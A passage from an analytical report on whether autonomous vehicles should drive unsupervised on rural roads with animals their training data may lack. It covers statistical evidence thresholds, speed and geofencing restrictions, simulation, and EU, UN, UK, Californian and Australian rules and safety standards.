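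The number of cities alone doesn't show how well the software generalises. Success in a city where Waymo drove a million supervised miles before opening shows that its preparation works, while success after only a few thousand would mean the software already carried over most of what it needed. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the amount of local driving before launch and the intervention rate on the first day, before any local data entered the training set. The Good-Turing count of encounter types could supplement these figures, since two cities with equal mileage may differ greatly in how many new things a car meets.

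### Driverless trucks among cattle

Driverless trucks already work on rural roads in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region in West Texas. Atlas Energy Solutions owns and operates 28 trucks that use Kodiak AI's driving system and carry sand to oil wells with nobody on board. The companies' partnership began in 2024.

Lauren Harper, Kodiak's chief of staff, described the conditions in a webinar reported by Trucknews. The roads are narrow, carry traffic in both directions and often have ditches instead of shoulders. They have no lane markings, and they shift so often that the trucks can't depend on a detailed map. They are open to the public, and Harper said the trucks meet cows, people on foot and cowboys, among others.

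This is some evidence that driverless vehicles can work outside well-marked city streets. Without lane lines or a fixed map, which most city driving provides, a system has to find the drivable ground for itself.

It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar animals. The trucks run between a conveyor system and well sites in a single region, so Kodiak can collect data on the same roads and the same sorts of cattle for years. The system has probably been trained on many similar cows by now. Harper also did not say how many cows the trucks had met, at what speeds, or how often they had braked too late. To show with 95% confidence that a truck fails in fewer than one cow encounter in 100, Kodiak would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

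## The case for keeping driving systems to places where they have training experience

Companies often test with a driver on board before they let their cars drive alone in a new region, as Waymo was doing on a Texas highway in January 2026. The data-coverage argument would turn this practice into a rule. It has four steps:

1. A company can demonstrate safety only for conditions like those in its training and test data.
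2. Country roads hold encounters that those data lack.
3. A system may not detect that an encounter is unfamiliar, so nobody can count on it to slow down or call for help.
4. The system should therefore not drive on such roads without human supervision.

There is strong evidence that training data lack many encounters that occur on rural roads, since most public driving data come from cities and even large private collections contain little rural driving. There is also good evidence that systems often fail to flag what is unfamiliar. In one road-obstacle test, a closed-set detector missed about three-quarters of the objects and gave no warning. In *AutoAgent0*'s simulator tests, a warning based on the driving model's uncertainty never triggered during a run with animals crossing.

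The claim about demonstrating safety concerns what a company can prove, and a system may well be safe on roads where nobody has tested it. Ben-David and colleagues showed that, without labelled data from a new setting, a system can fail there even if the setting differs only slightly from the one it was trained in. Results from elsewhere still provide some evidence, however. ReCogDrive learned to brake for some animals from examples of people and cars, so a good record with cattle is at least weak evidence that a system will handle llamas well.

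The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that the company must prove safety first and that the harm caused by waiting is acceptable. Someone who accepts the first three steps but rejects this judgement could still favour unsupervised driving on country roads if the cars seemed likely to prevent more deaths than they caused.

### Partial versions of the argument

Several people have made parts of this argument without drawing its conclusion. Schmidt, who works at BMW, and colleagues write that current systems operate reliably only in particular weather, on particular road types and within geofenced areas (areas with a boundary set on a map). They give an unfamiliar animal in front of the car as one example of a difficult case. The remedies they propose are technical, namely adding the missing cases to the training data and using a separate detector to flag input that the data do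 not cover.

Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that regulators need evidence that a robotaxi recognises situations outside its normal operation and takes a safe default action. The article's examples are ambulances, police officers directing traffic and roadworks, but the same test would also apply to a loose horse. Tsipursky wants safety tests to cover the limits of what robotaxis can do, not to keep robotaxis off the road.

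Concern for the animals themselves leads to similar demands. For *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 articles, 39 online videos and 11 online discussions, and interviewed eight experts. Collisions and failures to detect animals were among the main concerns. The review left out papers that dealt only with detection algorithms, so it doesn't show how often detection fails.

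Australia's National Transport Commission, which advises governments on transport rules, published a public submission whose writer wants the country to proceed gradually. Australia would allow supervised systems first, gather data safely, and judge companies on measures such as the distance driven between near misses. In practice, this is close to the data-coverage argument because it makes local experience a condition for removing the driver.

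### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its encounters with animals. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a company needs 3,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its system misses fewer than one animal in 1,000. If a car meets an animal that requires a response once per 100,000 km, those encounters would take 300 million km, or about 70% of the distance that Waymo's cars had covered without a driver by June 2026.

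A single miss raises the requirement a good deal:

| Misses | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300 million km |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470 million km |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630 million km |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050 million km |

A system that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

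Pooling different animals hides the results for rarer ones, which matter most here. If 95% of the 3,000 encounters involve deer, only 150 involve other animals. A record with no misses then shows only that the miss rate for those other animals is below 3/150, or 2%. A company could never collect 3,000 encounters with llamas alone on public roads.

The software also changes while the company collects its evidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 km a day needs 1,000 days to cover 300 million km. By then the company will probably have retrained the networks many times, so the early encounters will have tested software that no longer runs in any car. The company can replay old recordings through the new version, but only as an open-loop test, in which the software's decisions don't affect what happens next.

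These figures depend on the target, and one miss in 1,000 may be far stricter than what society accepts from human drivers. According to State Farm, one American driver in 145 hits an animal each year, which is about one collision per 2.9 million km if each driver covers 20,000 km a year. By the rule of three, 8.7 million km without a collision would show that a system hits animals less often than people do. That is only 3% of the distance the stricter target requires. The comparison would have to cover similar roads and count only collisions serious enough for an insurance claim. A clean record over that distance is also unlikely, since even a system that hit animals half as often as people would average one or two collisions. Still, a company could collect this evidence in months.

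A target based on deaths would be a poor substitute because it would take a lot of driving to demonstrate and would barely test how the car handles animals. The EU's rules for automated vehicles suggest 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. The United States has about one death for every 8,000 insurance claims for animal collisions. At that ratio, a car could hit an animal every 1,250 hours before such collisions alone reached the limit, which is about 40 times the hourly rate for an American who drives an hour a day.

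### Place as a stand-in for coverage

A car kept inside a geofence can still meet unexpected animals and road users. In May 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a deer in Burlingame, a suburb of San Francisco. If a car met an unfamiliar animal once per 2 million km in a city and once per 100,000 km on country roads, staying in the city would cut the rate by 95%, but a fleet that covered 400 million km there would still have 200 such encounters. A geofence can also exclude roads that the system could handle, such as a fenced dual carriageway through farmland.

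Limiting a system by location is practical because a car can usually determine which road it is on, whereas it has no dependable way to detect that an animal is unfamiliar. Country roads also tend to combine unfamiliar encounters with high speed and darkness, so the same delay in detection does more harm there.

This objection therefore applies to the rule's wording more than its purpose. "Where it has training experience" should refer to encounters, speeds and light as well as places. A company with thousands of recordings of deer from Sweden may be ready for a Norwegian forest road where it has never driven, but not for a Swedish lane full of horse riders. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a geographic limit, because somebody has to decide which encounters are similar enough to those in the training data.

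### Whether a general braking response is enough

If a few responses are enough to handle most hazards, a car might cope with a llama by braking for anything solid in its path. The company would then need evidence of how well the car brakes for solid objects in general, not for llamas specifically.

European law already applies a version of this idea at low speed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves. The manufacturer specifies a "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. In the tests, the car has to stop for this object behind a curve, on ramps and in a parking space. The regulation requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and it does not list animal species.

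The regulation also limits these cars to 30 km/h, a speed from which a car can stop in about 8.5 m. At that distance even a cat is fairly large in the image and returns plenty of lidar points. At 100 km/h, the system has to detect the animal more than 60 m away, where shadows and overhanging branches cause many more false alarms. ReCogDrive's braking transferred only partly to new animals, even at 40 km/h or less. General braking is therefore a good answer to the data-coverage argument in a car park, but it is unproven on a fast country road and is the wrong response to a ridden horse.

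People can get a driving licence without having met every animal. According to Horse & Hound, not every candidate can encounter a horse during the British driving test, so examiners assess awareness, anticipation and planning with whatever road users appear. One could ask why a driving system should be held to a stricter standard.

A driving examiner can infer how a learner will handle situations outside the test because people's driving skills are connected in ways that examiners understand fairly well. A learner who slows for a nervous cyclist will probably also slow for a nervous horse. Neural networks do not reliably generalise this way. In *Fail2Drive*, models that could follow vehicles ran into people walking in the lane. The comparison with learners would be fair if a company showed that a system's good results on one kind of road user predict good results on another. It could test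 this by leaving some kinds out of training and measuring the system's performance on them.

### Collecting data on roads the system has not learned

A complete ban would be circular, because a system kept off country roads could never gain experience of them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the international motoring federation FIA makes a related point, saying that the true test of these systems will come from operational experience.

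The argument allows for this, since it rules out only unsupervised driving, but supervised driving is expensive. At an average of 60 km/h, 300 million km takes 5 million hours. If the company pays its supervisors $30 an hour, that is $150 million for a single target in one region. Tesla avoids most of this cost because its customers supervise the cars. At their first-year rate in Australia and New Zealand, they would cover 300 million km in less than two years.

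But customers are not trained test drivers, and other road users did not agree to take part. Even paid supervisors sometimes fail, as in the Tempe crash and Avride's collision with the duck.

Supervised driving is meant to show how the system behaves, but the driver's interventions also remove some of that evidence. When the driver brakes for a cow, nobody learns whether the system would have braked half a second later. The company can reconstruct the scene in a simulator and let the software continue, but the result depends on how realistic the reconstruction is. Counting every intervention as a failure is simpler and safer, though it makes a system look worse when its driver is more cautious.

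### The cost of keeping driverless cars away

Keeping driving systems off rural roads leaves the people who use those roads with the risks of human driving. Tsipursky cites an IIHS study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. If a similar reduction were possible on country roads, a delay of several years would lead to many avoidable deaths.

Crashes with animals killed 210 people in the United States in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly 39,000 road deaths that year. If every car were driverless and such deaths became ten times as common, total road deaths would rise by about 5%. A fall of about 5% in other road deaths would offset that increase. This is a strong objection to excluding driverless cars only because they might hit deer.

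The calculation leaves out horse riders, people walking in the road and slow farm vehicles, which are also unfamiliar to many systems, and it gives no weight to the animals. Above all, the 68% reduction comes mostly from city driving, and nobody has shown the same reduction on narrow, unlit roads at 100 km/h. The objection therefore relies on a result carrying over from one set of conditions to another, which the data-coverage argument gives reason to doubt.

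In an October 2026 submission to the Australian Senate, Tesla asked for the national law on automated vehicles to take effect in 2027 instead of 2029 and said this would save hundreds of lives, according to Tesla Mag. But the collision figures in the submission come from cars supervised by human drivers.

In a submission to the National Transport Commission, Brady and Tranter (2024) point out that private vehicles are the only means of transport in many rural and remote Australian communities, especially First Nations communities, and that people there cannot buy the latest models. If driverless technology comes first in expensive new cars, lifting a restriction would help these communities slowly. A shared driverless service might help them much sooner, particularly people who can't drive, and the restriction would then do them more harm.

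### Restrictions short of a ban

A company could also reduce the risk by changing how and when the car drives. Lower speed is the most dependable option, because it helps with every kind of animal and needs no recognition of what is unfamiliar. If the system can first detect an animal at distance d, its delay is t and it brakes at a, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

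With braking at 8 m/s², this gives:

| Delay before full braking | Animal detectable at 40 m | Animal detectable at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 78 km/h | 98 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 67 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 58 km/h | 76 km/h |

If an unfamiliar shape delays braking by another half second, slowing from 78 to 67 km/h offsets the added stopping distance. A 30 km trip then takes about 27 minutes instead of 23. Drivers behind the slower car may take risks to overtake it, so the lower speed suits quiet lanes better than busy main roads. If the system never detects the animal, driving more slowly can't prevent a collision, but it makes the impact less severe.

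Restricting service to daylight would solve only part of the problem. In December, it would exclude most of the morning and evening hours when wildlife accidents are most common, but in June much of that time is light. It would also do little about horse riders and herds being moved between fields, which are mainly out during the day.

Simulation is the easiest source of encounters. At one minute each, 3,000 simulated encounters take 50 hours on one computer. But the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the miss rate only in the simulator. If simulated deer are easier to see than real ones, more runs make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate. A company could use a few hundred real encounters to check whether the simulator predicts the system's reactions, then use the simulator to vary speed, light and species. This is a reasonable compromise, though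 it works best for animals that the company's vehicles have also encountered on real roads.

Handing over control when conditions become unfamiliar is too slow for most encounters with animals. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 m first. A driverless car can only stop or ask a remote operator for advice. Under the EU rules, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² in such a precautionary stop, and at that rate it needs 96 m to stop from 100 km/h. Handovers are better suited to fog or an unmapped road, which the system can often detect well in advance. They also require a reliable signal that conditions are unfamiliar, which the uncertainty warning in *AutoAgent0* did not provide.

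A company could address most of the concerns behind this argument by first collecting data with a supervising driver on board, then running driverless cars slowly on the roads where it has evidence, and raising the speed as the evidence grows.

### How current rules set the ODD

In the European Union, the manufacturer sets the conditions and boundaries of a car's operational design domain (ODD). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the car to recognise them and to stop safely when it reaches a boundary. The conditions it lists are rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. Unfamiliar animals are not on the list, so a car that meets one can still count as within its ODD.

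Apart from automated parking, the regulation covers only fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a predefined route. Under a related scheme, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and the 2026 amendment starts to lift this limit for automated parking. The geographical restriction does not depend on training data, so a manufacturer could define an area full of livestock if it convinced the approval authority that the system was safe there.

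An example table that helps manufacturers identify test scenarios includes animals that stand in the lane, move into or out of it, or are in the next lane or on the shoulder. A second table gives example responses, but only to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. In the minimum collision scenarios, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. There is no equivalent scenario for an animal, and a running deer is much faster than the pedestrian or the cyclist.

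Manufacturers must add scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations within the system's operational design domain, which on a forest road should include deer. They must also support their assumptions with evidence such as data collection and accident records. An authority could use these provisions to demand evidence about animals, but the performance and scenario requirements do not oblige manufacturers to state which animals were in the training data.

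The United Nations approved its first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two texts, for two groups of countries:

- UN Regulation 185 provides for approvals that member countries recognise. It is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.
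- Global Technical Regulation 26 covers countries such as the United States, which must decide for themselves whether to adopt it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on how the draft might affect American rules.

Both depend mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global regulation does not set a single performance threshold. The system must match a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For passing horses, this is a better standard than average driving, because drivers often pass them too closely. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers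 would explain how they apply this standard and allow for national differences. An authority might use this guidance to ask how a system handles kangaroos in Australia or moose in Sweden.

The UN text covers animals more explicitly than the EU rules do. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) show that an annex lists animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. The annex is a method for deriving scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is declared to operate, so it applies to animals that are part of those conditions. In May 2026, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts objected that a car might then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question to July.

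Two proposals for the guidance followed in July, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs. One would have safety cases account for the less predictable behaviour of children and animals, where relevant to the ODD. The other would name animals among the examples for driving situations and test scenarios. Neither would set a number of encounters or a maximum miss rate.

Training data may receive more attention in the next phase, which has to produce draft proposals by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the description of the operational design domain (ODD) and end-to-end AI among the topics. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies handle data, develop models and control changes, instead of setting technical requirements. An auditor could check that a company looks for gaps in its animal data without deciding how many examples of deer are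 enough.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the authorisation for a self-driving feature specifies the locations and circumstances in which it may be used. The feature must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Later rules and guidance will set the technical tests, including whether a company has to provide evidence of how its system handles horses on narrow lanes.

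In California, the manufacturer describes the ODD in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles and certifies that the car cannot drive itself outside it. The department's examples of restricted conditions include snow, fog and wet roads. Amendments it proposed in 2025 would require a company to test for at least 50,000 miles (80,000 km) in the intended ODD before moving to the next stage. This is a direct requirement for local experience, but a small one. If test cars met an average of one animal per 100,000 km, they would have a 45% chance of meeting none in 80,000 km.

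Australia has no national approval system for driverless cars yet. The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* describes the ODD much as the European rules do. The law is expected in 2029, so Australia still has time to decide what evidence a company must provide for roads with kangaroos and cattle.

### What the safety standards add

Two voluntary standards deal more directly with gaps in a system's abilities. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when every component works as intended but the design is not good enough, such as a detector that misses a moose. It divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

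| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Reduce the risk by changing or restricting the system |
| Unknown | No action possible yet | Search for them and make them known |

A company following the standard tries to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable, and restricting the ODD is one recognised way to do this. If tests show that the car misses moose at night, the company can improve the detector, add a thermal camera or keep the car off forest roads after dark. The standard therefore supports the data-coverage argument once engineers have found a weakness. For hazards they haven't found, it requires a reasonable search and an argument that the remaining risk is low, which is less strict than banning driving wherever the data have gaps.

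UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It comes closest to asking for evidence of training coverage, because its machine learning provisions call for an argument that the training and test data adequately represent the operational design domain (ODD). It also expects companies to keep watching for surprises after launch and to update the safety case when they find one. A company that includes country roads in its ODD would struggle to make that argument about its data if the data contained no livestock. But UL 4600 sets no minimum number of examples, so an independent assessor would have to decide whether 500 examples of deer, 40 of horses and none of llamas are enough.
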